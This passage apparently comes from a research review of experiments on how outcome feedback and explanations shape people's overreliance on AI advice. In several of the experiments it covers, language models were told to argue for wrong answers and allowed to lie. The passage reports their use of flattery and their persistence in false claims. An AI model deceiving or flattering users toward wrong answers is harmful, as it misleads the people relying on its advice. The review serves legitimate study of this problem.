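Feedback didn't help people judge the algorithm as a whole either. After they had seen forty outcomes, their ratings of its accuracy weren't reliably related to how well it had done on those cases. But everyone used the same algorithm, so its performance can't have differed much between participants, which would make any relationship hard to detect.

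The study measured the effects of explanations and feedback separately, but no group got both, so the results can't show whether feedback changes the effect of an explanation. Suppose the algorithm's average influence is 0.40 with a bare prediction, 0.50 with an explanation alone and 0.35 with feedback alone (invented numbers). If the influence were 0.45 with both, the explanation would still add 0.10, as it does without feedback. If it were 0.35, feedback would have cancelled the explanation's effect, and if it were 0.60, feedback would have strengthened it.

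### An explanation that reveals a flaw

Few other experiments have varied explanations and feedback separately. Jones and colleagues varied feedback separately from the form of the advice, which was either a conversation or a short hint. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) varied feedback separately from an explanation that could expose a fault in the algorithm.

In one experiment, 1,263 people guessed how many dots were in images that each contained between 942 and 3,084. In each of 16 rounds, participants made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. But the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were systematically too low. The explanation showed which areas the algorithm had counted and how it reached its total, without mentioning the bias.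 Participants got this explanation, the correct number after each round, both, or neither.

The explanation and the feedback each made people rely on the algorithm less than people who got neither. But only feedback improved their guesses, and Biermann and colleagues found some evidence that the explanation made certain participants' guesses worse. One likely reason is that the explanation gave people a reason to doubt the algorithm without showing them how to correct it. Someone who notices that the algorithm ignores the crowded centre still doesn't know whether to add 10% or 60%. Feedback gives them the correct number, so they can see how much to add and how far off their own guesses are.

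Feedback reduced reliance on a biased algorithm, but in the speed-dating experiments it increased reliance on an AI that was better than its users. An ideal learner would also rely less on the first and more on the second, so it can't be a general rule that feedback reduces overreliance.

The dot experiment is weaker evidence on whether the usual explanation effect fades, because its explanation lowered reliance from the start. The explanation and the feedback also gave people overlapping information, so those who had already seen that the algorithm's estimates were too low had less to learn from a picture of where it counts. A smaller explanation effect here would mean that the explanation no longer added much to people's doubts, rather than that they had stopped being swayed by it.

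Biermann and colleagues also tested whether people could adjust to changing advice. They gave participants both aids and varied the images, so that the algorithm was accurate when the dots were evenly spread and its estimates were too low when they were not. They found some evidence that people discriminated between good and bad advice, relying on the algorithm more when it was accurate. The conditions helped, because the cause of the errors was visible in the image and the explanation showed people where to look. Since everyone in this part of the study had both aids, the results can't show whether either one alone would have been enough.

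### Comparing across studies

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies to look for an interaction between explanations and feedback across experiments. Each study measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Only ten gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally. Three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

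The outcome was synergy, meaning how much better people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), so people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In studies with both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

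Synergy is a better measure of discrimination than plain accuracy because people can't achieve positive synergy by always following the AI or always ignoring it. They have to follow it in the right cases.

But the evidence that feedback and explanations together raise synergy above zero is weak, because the interval extends well below zero. If the AI was better than the people, they could have achieved the rest of the improvement, from −0.31 to zero, by following every recommendation, including the wrong ones. The result is therefore compatible with feedback making people who see explanations more overreliant.

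The comparison also rests on few studies, and those with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, researchers may be more likely to give feedback on tasks where people can check an explanation themselves. Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random, and found no sign that feedback made the charts more useful for accuracy. Their intervals for that outcome were also wide, so a modest benefit remains possible.

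## Experiments on AI advisers that argue their case in conversation

Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback protects people from a chatbot that argues for wrong answers. It did when the chatbot had always been wrong before. When the chatbot had always been right, feedback made people more likely to follow it when it then gave wrong advice. In both cases, people who got feedback still followed wrong advice more often after a conversation than after a bare recommendation.

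### Five questions and an adviser with a fixed answer

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question concerned a jar of sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and is full on day 10. Participants had to say whether it was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and participants got only about half of them right.

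They then discussed five of these questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. In the first experiment, conversations averaged just over a minute. After each conversation, participants answered the question again.

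The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. They covered questions that participants had answered with great confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer all four times, twice or never. An adviser that was always right therefore corrected two confident mistakes, while one that was always wrong disputed two correct answers and endorsed two mistakes.

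Every adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four questions and disagreed on the other two. How often an adviser agrees with them can help people judge advisers when they get no feedback, but here it could not help participants tell the advisers apart.

On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer. The main result is the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer.

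### The same advisers with and without feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students went through the same procedure without feedback. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 90% |
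| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong four times | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, their persuasiveness differed by 34 points, and the interaction between feedback and track record was statistically significant for these two groups. The two experiments took place at different times with different students, but Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

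Feedback worked mostly by reducing trust that was high from the start. In the group whose adviser was always wrong, 56% of the students who disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer. By the fourth question, after three rounds of feedback, this had fallen to 35%. Without feedback, the rate did not change systematically over the four questions.

The rate then rose from 35% on the fourth question to 61% on the fifth. The likely reason is how the researchers chose the fifth question. They wanted to give the adviser the best chance of persuading people, so they picked a question about which the participant had been especially unsure. Average confidence was 21% in Experiment 1 and 23% in Experiment 2, compared with more than 90% on the first four questions. People who are nearly guessing might change their answer even if nobody persuades them. Jones and colleagues estimate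 the chance of this as

Chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the person's confidence in their first answer. At 21% confidence, this gives about 40%. The 61% who followed the adviser with the worst record is therefore only about 21 points above what the researchers would expect from guessing, but it is still reliably higher. The students hadn't forgotten the adviser's record. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that was always right. They seem to have followed an adviser they distrusted because they had no firm view of their own.

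These rates don't measure overreliance on their own, because the adviser was right on the fifth question for about half of the students. Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, students followed wrong advice 96% of the time if the adviser had always been right, and 71% of the time if it had been right twice. They give no such figure for the adviser that had always been wrong, but their overall rates and group sizes imply that students followed about 75% of its wrong advice and between 40% and 54% of its right advice.

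If so, the drop from 95% to 61% came more from students rejecting right advice than wrong advice. Feedback made them warier of a bad adviser but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. These figures come from only 36 students, so the difference between right and wrong advice could be due to chance. However, the confidence ratings show a similar pattern, and there the difference from the group with the always-right adviser just reached statistical significance.

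With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because an ideal learner would choose the other answer. Four cases are too few to be sure that an adviser is always wrong, but the students seem to have been far from using this strategy.

### Conversation compared with a bare recommendation

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to eight groups. The groups differed in whether students received feedback, whether the adviser had been right or wrong on all four earlier questions, and whether the advice came as a conversation or a bare recommendation, which was a single message that gave the adviser's answer and called it correct.

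The researchers also made the fifth question much harder for the adviser. They chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore overreliance in Schemmer and colleagues' narrow sense of giving up a right answer for a wrong one. By the formula above, fewer than 3% of students would have switched by chance.

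The table shows the share of students who switched. Jones and colleagues report the percentages for the eight groups but not the comparisons in the last two columns, which are calculated from those percentages.

| Adviser's record | Feedback | Conversation | Bare recommendation | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | No | 38% | 19% | 19 | 2.6 |
| Right four times | Yes | 67% | 25% | 42 | 6.1 |
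| Wrong four times | No | 48% | 16% | 32 | 4.8 |
| Wrong four times | Yes | 21% | 6% | 15 | 4.2 |

Feedback had opposite effects depending on the adviser's record. If the adviser had always been wrong, feedback reduced overreliance in conversations from 48% to 21%, and 21% is not reliably above the chance level. If the adviser had always been right, feedback raised overreliance from 38% to 67%. Each group had about fifty students, so the margin of error for each change is just under 20 points, and neither change is likely to be due to chance.

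The two changes almost cancel out. If half of users had an adviser with one record and half had an adviser with the other, they would follow 43% of the wrong advice in conversations without feedback and 44% in conversations with it. Students learned from the feedback how good the adviser had been, but this helped them on the fifth question only if the adviser had been wrong before.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

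Whether feedback weakened the advantage of conversation over a bare recommendation depends on how we measure it. When the adviser had always been wrong, students who got no feedback followed its wrong advice 32 percentage points more often after a conversation than after a bare recommendation. With feedback, the difference was 15 points, so by this measure the advantage seems to have roughly halved.

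Measured by the odds ratio, however, conversation had almost the same effect on switching with and without feedback. The odds of switching are the share of people who switched divided by the share who did not. Without feedback, the odds were 0.92 (48 ÷ 52) after a conversation and 0.19 (16 ÷ 84) after a bare recommendation, so conversation multiplied them by about 4.8. With feedback, it multiplied them by about 4.2.

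The two measures differ because feedback also made students less willing to follow bare recommendations. Suppose that conversation always multiplied the odds of switching by 4.8. It would raise a rate of 16% to 48%, a gain of 32 points, but a rate of 6% only to about 24%, a gain of 18 points. The actual gain with feedback was 15 points. Most of the apparent weakening is therefore what we would expect if students trusted the adviser less in general but the relative effect of its arguments stayed the same.

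Percentage points are the better measure of harm. For every hundred pieces of wrong advice from a bad adviser, conversation led to 32 extra mistakes without feedback and 15 with it. The odds ratio is more useful for working out what the students learned. If they had learned to discount the adviser's arguments specifically, the effect of conversation should have been much smaller with feedback on both measures.

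The experiment was too small to settle the question on either measure. A rate of 6% in a group of about fifty is three students. The odds ratio with feedback would be 6.4 if one fewer had switched and 3.1 if one more had. Even the drop from 32 points to 15 has a margin of error of about 21 points, so it could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback made the adviser's track record matter more in conversations than in bare recommendations. This three-way interaction was not significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a substantial difference.

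For the adviser that had always been right, the advantage of conversation on both measures was larger with feedback than without it, rising from 19 to 42 points and from an odds ratio of 2.6 to 6.1. The 23-point increase could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 24 points. But it fits the theory that feedback on an accurate adviser mostly confirms its convincing arguments.

The first four questions allow a rough comparison over time. Among students who got feedback on an adviser that was always wrong, the share who switched to its answer when they disagreed changed as follows:

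| | First question | Fourth question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61% | 42% |
| Bare recommendation | 29% | 4% |
| Difference in points | 32 | 38 |

Students had seen no outcomes before the first question and three before the fourth. They followed the wrong advice less on the fourth question, but the gap between conversation and bare recommendations had not shrunk. The drop was statistically significant only for bare recommendations, and each figure comes from roughly half of a group, because the adviser agreed with the other half. Still, these results show no sign that three errors in a row taught students to ignore the adviser's arguments in particular.

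### What conversation adds to an explanation

The advantage of conversation in these experiments is probably larger than the effect of an ordinary explanation, because the model can also build rapport and flatter the user. No group received a fixed written explanation, so the results can't separate the effect of the model's reasons from the effect of the conversation.

Other experiments suggest that back-and-forth exchange adds to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares conversations with 200-word messages, both meant to change people's political opinions. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. The message must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.5, so roughly a third of the conversation's effect came from something the message lacked. That proportion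 could differ for questions with right answers.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) made a similar comparison with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Some participants explored explanations of the AI's predictions on a dashboard, and others asked for them in a chat. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat powered by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suggest that these interactive explanations made people think they understood the system better than they did.

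Flattery may help make conversation persuasive. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations from their four experiments. When the AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would switch were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view.

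A conversation can also expose a bad argument. When the AI advisers had to defend a wrong answer, they gave up defending it in 8% of conversations, and in more than half of those about the sourdough question. When an adviser gave up, only 8% of the participants who had disagreed with it switched to its assigned answer, compared with 71% otherwise. Some of the conversations in Experiment 3 ended this way, so a model that gave up less often would probably have persuaded more students. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in Experiment 4, did not give up in any of its 702 conversations.

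### Human advisers with the same track record

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers recruited adults online rather than students, and the 263 who received advice all got feedback as well. The adviser had been right on either all four earlier questions or two of them. The fifth question was one the participant had answered confidently. The adviser again disagreed, and was right about half the time.

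| Adviser | Right four times | Right twice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A better record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but had no reliable effect for human advisers, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. People therefore learned something from the outcomes besides how often their adviser had been right, because otherwise human and AI advisers with the same record should have gained about the same amount of trust.

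One possible reason is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they defended. When they argued for a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One human adviser insisted that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback then showed that the adviser's answer was right, but the explanation gave people little reason to think the adviser had known it. Participants estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made errors about equally often, but rated the AI as more reliable.

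If this is the reason, explanations affect how much people learn from feedback, because a right answer looks like competence when the argument for it is fluent and like luck when the argument is confused. Another possibility is that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, so they take a machine's past performance as a better guide to its next answer. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI, although the researchers had not told them. The experiment does not separate these two possibilities.

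GPT-5 was also more persuasive before it had a track record. When participants disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they switched to the adviser's answer 83% of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50% of the time if it was a human. The human advisers were ordinary participants without special knowledge of the questions, but their lack of skill may not fully explain the gap. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive on social and political issues than a group of humans that included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

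### Telling true claims from false ones

People could tell right advice from wrong to some extent before they received any feedback. On the first question of Experiments 1 and 2, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Across all four experiments, the figures for AI advisers were 82% and 60%.

This advantage for true claims mostly disappeared on the fifth question. In the three experiments where the adviser could be either right or wrong on that question, people switched 81% of the time when the AI was right and 78% when it was wrong. The main reason seems to be the choice of questions rather than anything people learned along the way. Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage is about 1 point for people who are 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who are 90% confident. Those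 who are both confident and correct tend to resist, presumably because they know enough to see what is wrong with the argument. (Part of the advantage also comes from conversations in which the AI gave up on a false claim.)

Bare recommendations gave people nothing to examine. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched as follows:

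| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare recommendation | 25% | 32% |
| Difference in points | 56 | 16 |

Conversation made students more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but it raised acceptance of right advice much more. It therefore improved discrimination between the two while also increasing overreliance. Students who saw right advice had different advisers from those who saw wrong advice, but without feedback they had little way of knowing this.

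Without feedback, students did not use the errors they noticed to judge the adviser. Those whose adviser was always wrong rejected about half of its arguments against their correct answers, yet on the fifth question they were no warier of it than students whose adviser had always been right. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, feedback would help more by confirming errors students already suspected than by helping them spot errors.

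In another experiment, however, people did become warier without feedback. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid bonuses to the most accurate. For each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Participants learned the correct answers only at the end. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, as the persuader, people chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

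The rate for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, or 14 points over the whole quiz. The rate for right answers did not decline significantly. A second model, DeepSeek v3, produced a similar pattern. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline, because people who talked to human persuaders did not become harder to persuade.

The questions may explain the difference from the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, and some of the wrong options were easy to reject. For example, one question asked which famous painting Edvard Munch made, *The Scream* or the invented *The Ballet of the Swan*. People who knew the answer could see that the AI was wrong, which in effect gave them feedback. Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude less often after it had argued against a right answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident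 in that answer. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The models' repetitive style may also have made them less persuasive, but the researchers did not vary style separately.

So people who know enough about a subject to catch an AI's mistakes can sometimes learn to distrust it without being told the answers. Outside feedback matters most on subjects people know little about, where they are also most likely to need advice.

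### Students, short runs and extreme records

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. People with more at stake might check an adviser's arguments more carefully. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults, but all of them got feedback, so there was no group without feedback to compare them with. The researchers also instructed the advisers to argue for wrong answers. An AI that gives a wrong answer by mistake might argue less persuasively or give up less easily.

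People lost trust in a terrible adviser within five conversations, but five is too few to show whether they would stop being swayed by its arguments after fifty. GPT-4.5 is also an old model now, and the results from GPT-5 suggest that newer systems are less likely to abandon a false position. That would remove one of the signs in a conversation that can alert users to bad advice.

The extreme track records limit the results most. The AI in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues was right 84% of the time. If its errors came at random, it would have about a 50% chance of being right in all of the first four cases and about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being wrong in all four. About half of its users would therefore start with the kind of record that, in Experiment 3, made feedback increase overreliance in conversations from 38% to 67%, and almost none would start with the kind that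 made feedback reduce it. Over fifty cases, nearly all users would see some errors scattered among many more correct answers, a kind of record that Jones and colleagues did not test.

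## Experiments in which every participant saw the outcomes

The best-known evidence that explanations increase overreliance comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which every participant received feedback. So feedback did not prevent the effect, although it may have weakened or even removed it by the last few reviews.

Few studies give people outcomes to learn from. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 124 studies, only six of which offered outcome feedback.

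### Three tasks with a running score

Besides the fifty beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues used fifty Amazon book reviews and twenty questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the test questions. Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who got advice saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so the study measured the effect of adding explanations to these.

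For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted only words that supported the AI's answer. For the test questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences for that answer. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a study guide and wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same style. These explanations therefore resemble the reasons a language model gives when asked to defend a particular answer.

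Participants had good reason to watch for errors. In the review tasks they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 84% and miss the bonus. The screen also showed participants their accuracy so far.

The test questions very probably came with the same feedback. Bansal and colleagues call the procedure very similar to the one for reviews, and the changes they list concern screening, pay and the exclusion of careless participants. Berger and colleagues also classify all three tasks as giving feedback. But each test question had four options, so a participant who rejected the AI's answer and got the question wrong would not know whether the AI had been right, unless the screen also showed the correct answer.

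### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

Explanations made little difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw one-sided highlights. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the other two tasks showed no significant difference either.

On beer reviews and test questions, however, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. An earlier pilot study on beer reviews, with a simpler AI and 50 people per group, found the same pattern.

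The overall results allow a rough estimate of the drop on beer reviews. Wrong recommendations made up 16% of the reviews. If overall accuracy fell by one percentage point while accuracy on right advice rose, accuracy on wrong advice must have fallen by more than 1 ÷ 0.16, or about six points. Because participants had only two options, overreliance would have risen by the same amount. This is only an indication, because the one-point fall is uncertain.

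Better explanations, with phrases highlighted by one of the researchers instead of the AI, did not significantly increase accuracy. But on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. Even after seeing 50 outcomes, participants had not learned that the AI was no more helpful with these explanations than with the score alone.

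Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the study's public data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They pooled everyone who got advice, so their results show the overall effect of the advice, not the effect of the explanations. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from the averages and differences they report.

| Task | AI right: people alone | AI right: people with AI | AI wrong: people alone | AI wrong: people with AI |
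|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 81% | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| Book reviews | 89% | 95% | 81% | 70% |
| Test questions | 58% | 83% | 59% | 44% |

Participants' answers matched 27% of the AI's wrong recommendations on beer reviews and 30% on book reviews. People who saw no advice gave the same wrong answers 14% and 19% of the time, so about half of the apparent overreliance on beer reviews and nearly two thirds of it on book reviews would have happened anyway.

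The people working alone also got feedback, so comparing the groups accounts for whatever participants learned about the task itself. The comparison suggests that people with advice were fairly selective about following it. On beer reviews, right advice cut their error rate from 19% to 8%, removing more than half of the mistakes they would have made alone. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 86% to 73%, a loss of about 15% of the answers they would have got right. Results for book reviews were similar. On the test questions, which people found much harder, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about a quarter.

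Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people were worse at telling right advice from wrong across ten datasets, which include both sets of reviews. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Accuracy was higher than with AI advice when a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. This method probably improved accuracy by more than one percentage point in every dataset except the beer reviews. The beer participants may have used their advice unusually well, but the datasets differ in too many ways to attribute this to the feedback.

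Wrong advice seems to have kept misleading participants throughout the run. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with advice did worse than those working alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. Everyone saw the reviews in the same order, so this includes the last error in each set of fifty. If the eight errors fell at random, the last one would typically come at around the 45th review. By then participants had seen the AI fail several times, but its wrong advice still misled some of them. The result doesn't show whether explanations were still adding to the harm.

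### Why book reviews were different

When the AI misjudged a book review, participants were about 5% more accurate with one-sided highlights than with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that feedback may explain this. Most people working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so participants may have seen it make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, even though its explanations were convincing. The researchers add that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

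The reanalysis gives some reason to doubt this account. Among the reviews that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right on 81% of the book reviews and 86% of the beer reviews. So the AI's mistakes were, if anything, easier to spot on beer reviews, where explanations increased overreliance. The account could still hold if a few glaring errors came early in the book reviews, since people might learn more from one glaring mistake than from several mild ones.

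A clearer difference is that the AI could help less with book reviews. People already did well on the reviews it got right, so it seldom corrected them. The table shows how often the AI would be right when it disagreed with a person working alone, alongside the share of participants who said they mostly ignored the AI. For the test questions, the table excludes disagreements in which both were wrong.

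| Task | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Participants who mostly ignored the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 42% | 30% |
| Beer reviews | 54% | 23% |
| Test questions | 57% | 11% |

An ideal learner would side with their own judgement on book reviews and with the AI on the other two tasks. The participants' reports follow the same order, which suggests that some of them learned from the outcomes whether the AI was worth consulting. But with only three tasks, the match could be a coincidence, or people may rely on advice more when a task is hard.

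Neither account fully explains why highlights helped. People with and without highlights saw the same errors, so they had the same chance to learn that the AI was fallible. If both groups became warier, the effect of explanations could shrink to zero but would not reverse. Because highlights reduced overreliance, they must have given people something that the confidence score did not.

The explanations may have exposed bad reasoning by the AI. Seventeen participants across the tasks reported using explanations to check the AI, and one of them became cautious after noticing that the AI focused on the wrong points. Someone who understands a book review can see at once, without feedback, that the highlighted words miss its meaning, although feedback could confirm the suspicion.

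The reversal could also be chance. Each participant saw only eight wrong recommendations, and people differed widely in how they handled them. Judging by the spread that Riedl and Weidmann report, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of this size is about seven points.

Highlights can also mislead people without persuading them. Among participants who mentioned using explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. A reader who skims the highlighted praise may miss a complaint at the end of the review. Learning that the answer was wrong would help only if the reader realised they had stopped reading too soon. They might instead blame the AI or their own judgement and keep skimming.

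### Participants who changed their approach

After the task, Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. They coded 409 of the answers and found 12 that described a change of strategy. One participant wrote, "I decided myself after seeing that sometimes Marvin failed me." (Marvin was the AI's name in the experiment.)

Twelve is a small number, but participants were not asked whether their approach had changed. Someone who began by trusting the AI and ended by ignoring it might have described only the final approach. People also adjust without noticing, so the reports can't show how many participants learned from feedback.

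These experiments show that people learned different things from seeing the outcomes. One participant in the book task followed the AI for a few rounds, got two answers wrong, and then read every review carefully without its help. A participant in the beer task started out working alone, made several mistakes, and switched to following the AI every time. The first participant became less overreliant, while the second would have accepted every wrong recommendation from then on. Because these changes go in opposite directions, an average over all participants might show almost no change.

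Riedl and Weidmann measured how much people differed in deference, meaning how strongly their accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and test questions, people differed almost as much in deference as in overall judgement. For example, suppose a typical participant has a 73% chance of answering correctly on a beer review when the AI is wrong. With the same overall judgement, someone one standard deviation more deferential would have about a 58% chance, and someone one standard deviation less deferential would have about an 84% chance.

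These differences cover the whole task. Some people may have started with a settled habit of trusting or ignoring machines, and others may have developed one as they saw the outcomes. Telling these groups apart would require tracking each person's choices from the first review to the last.

### What an average over fifty reviews hides

If highlights raised overreliance on beer reviews by six points on average, the effect may still have started at 12 points and fallen steadily to zero by the AI's eighth error. The data are public, so researchers could check by comparing the AI's first four errors with its last four. In this example, the effect would be about seven points smaller in the second half. But with about 100 people per group and four errors in each half, the margin of error for that difference would be roughly eight points. Combining all the groups that saw explanations would reduce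 the margin somewhat, though those groups saw different kinds of highlights.

The reviews also came in a fixed order, so the early and late errors were on different reviews, and the highlights may have been more misleading on some than on others. Results from the group working alone can show which reviews were harder, but not which highlights were more persuasive. Unlike the experiments by Ahn and colleagues, the study had no group without feedback, so even a clear decline might have had other causes.

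Berger, Burton and colleagues found that combining feedback with explanations was associated with higher synergy. This finding partly depends on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of only four studies with explanations among the ten with feedback. In that experiment, people with advice outperformed both the AI and people working alone on every task, with or without explanations. The synergy therefore can't be attributed to the explanations, which made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes on two of the three tasks.

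### Learning curves from other experiments

Trial-by-trial data from other experiments show that people can learn from outcomes in short runs. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed three published datasets and found that participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This increase in agreement shows greater overall reliance, and does not necessarily mean that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

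*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested learning from explanations more directly. Participants tried to predict an AI's decisions using its explanations. They had 20 training trials with feedback after each prediction, followed by 20 test trials without it. Depending on the group, the explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

Participants who saw fully correct explanations were, on average, reliably more accurate than chance by the seventh training trial and stayed so. No other group's accuracy differed reliably from chance during training. Towards the end, the group with 85% correct explanations did slightly better than the two groups with fewer correct explanations, so it might have learned more with longer training.

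This task differs from taking advice because participants had to predict what the AI would decide, not whether it would be right. But they would find it hard to judge whether a system's reasons are sound without first understanding how those reasons relate to its decisions. If a modest share of incorrect explanations is enough to prevent that understanding within 20 trials, users in most advice experiments have little chance of gaining it. In the beer task, the highlights only approximated what drove the AI's answer, and a separate program produced them after the AI had decided.

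Feedback works faster when the cue is simple. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment had to learn only what a single confidence score meant, and their discrimination improved greatly over fifty trials. Highlighted words change with every review, so users learn little from an error on one review about the highlights on the next.

### Legal cases with an accurate or an inaccurate AI

Two papers on legal judgements tracked trust and reliance over a series of cases. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was either high or low, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. Jones and colleagues describe the explanations as static text, so participants could not question them. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr,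 Rooks and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis and repeated the experiment, with comparable results.

Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the design can show whether one style of explanation persuades people more than another, but not whether explained advice persuades them more than advice without an explanation.

It is also unclear from the published abstracts whether participants learned the real sentence after each case. Participants relied more on the accurate AI, so they must have noticed the difference somehow, perhaps by seeing the outcomes or by finding the inaccurate AI's advice implausible compared with their own first estimates. The results are evidence about outcome feedback only if participants saw the outcomes.

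Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases. Participants' stated trust rose when the AI was accurate, as *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) also reports. If they did see the outcomes, this rise makes sense, because an ideal learner who had underrated a good adviser would come to trust it more. Steady reliance on the inaccurate AI would be harder to justify, because 20 cases should be enough to notice that an adviser is poor. But an ideal learner might have noticed within the first few cases and had no reason to change after that, so it matters how reliance changed over those early cases.

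Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that conversations had the largest advantage over a bare recommendation when people had feedback on an adviser that had always been right. In both cases, a good track record may have made people more willing to be persuaded. People who had learned that an adviser was poor may have discounted even its human-like explanations.

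But the difference could have been there from the first case, before participants had any experience of the AI. A human-like explanation may sound convincing when it supports a sensible sentence and absurd when it supports a wildly wrong one. If experience was responsible, the advantage of human-like explanations should have grown over the 20 cases with the accurate AI, or faded with the inaccurate one. The reported trends for trust and reliance don't show whether this happened, because they don't track the effect of explanation style over the cases.

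Kahr and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the AI more in earlier cases trusted it more in later ones, and that trust and reliance each predicted the other. These correlations may show that participants' experience in one case affected the next, but they would also appear if some people were more trusting than others throughout.

A follow-up, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), tested the effect of errors more directly by changing when they happened. Its 208 participants worked through 14 legal cases in which the AI made errors either early or late. Trust fell after both early and late errors, so participants noticed bad advice even after a run of good advice. However, Kahr's 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time, so a user who reports less trust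 after an error may still follow the next wrong recommendation.

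## Experiments that gave no feedback, or only during practice

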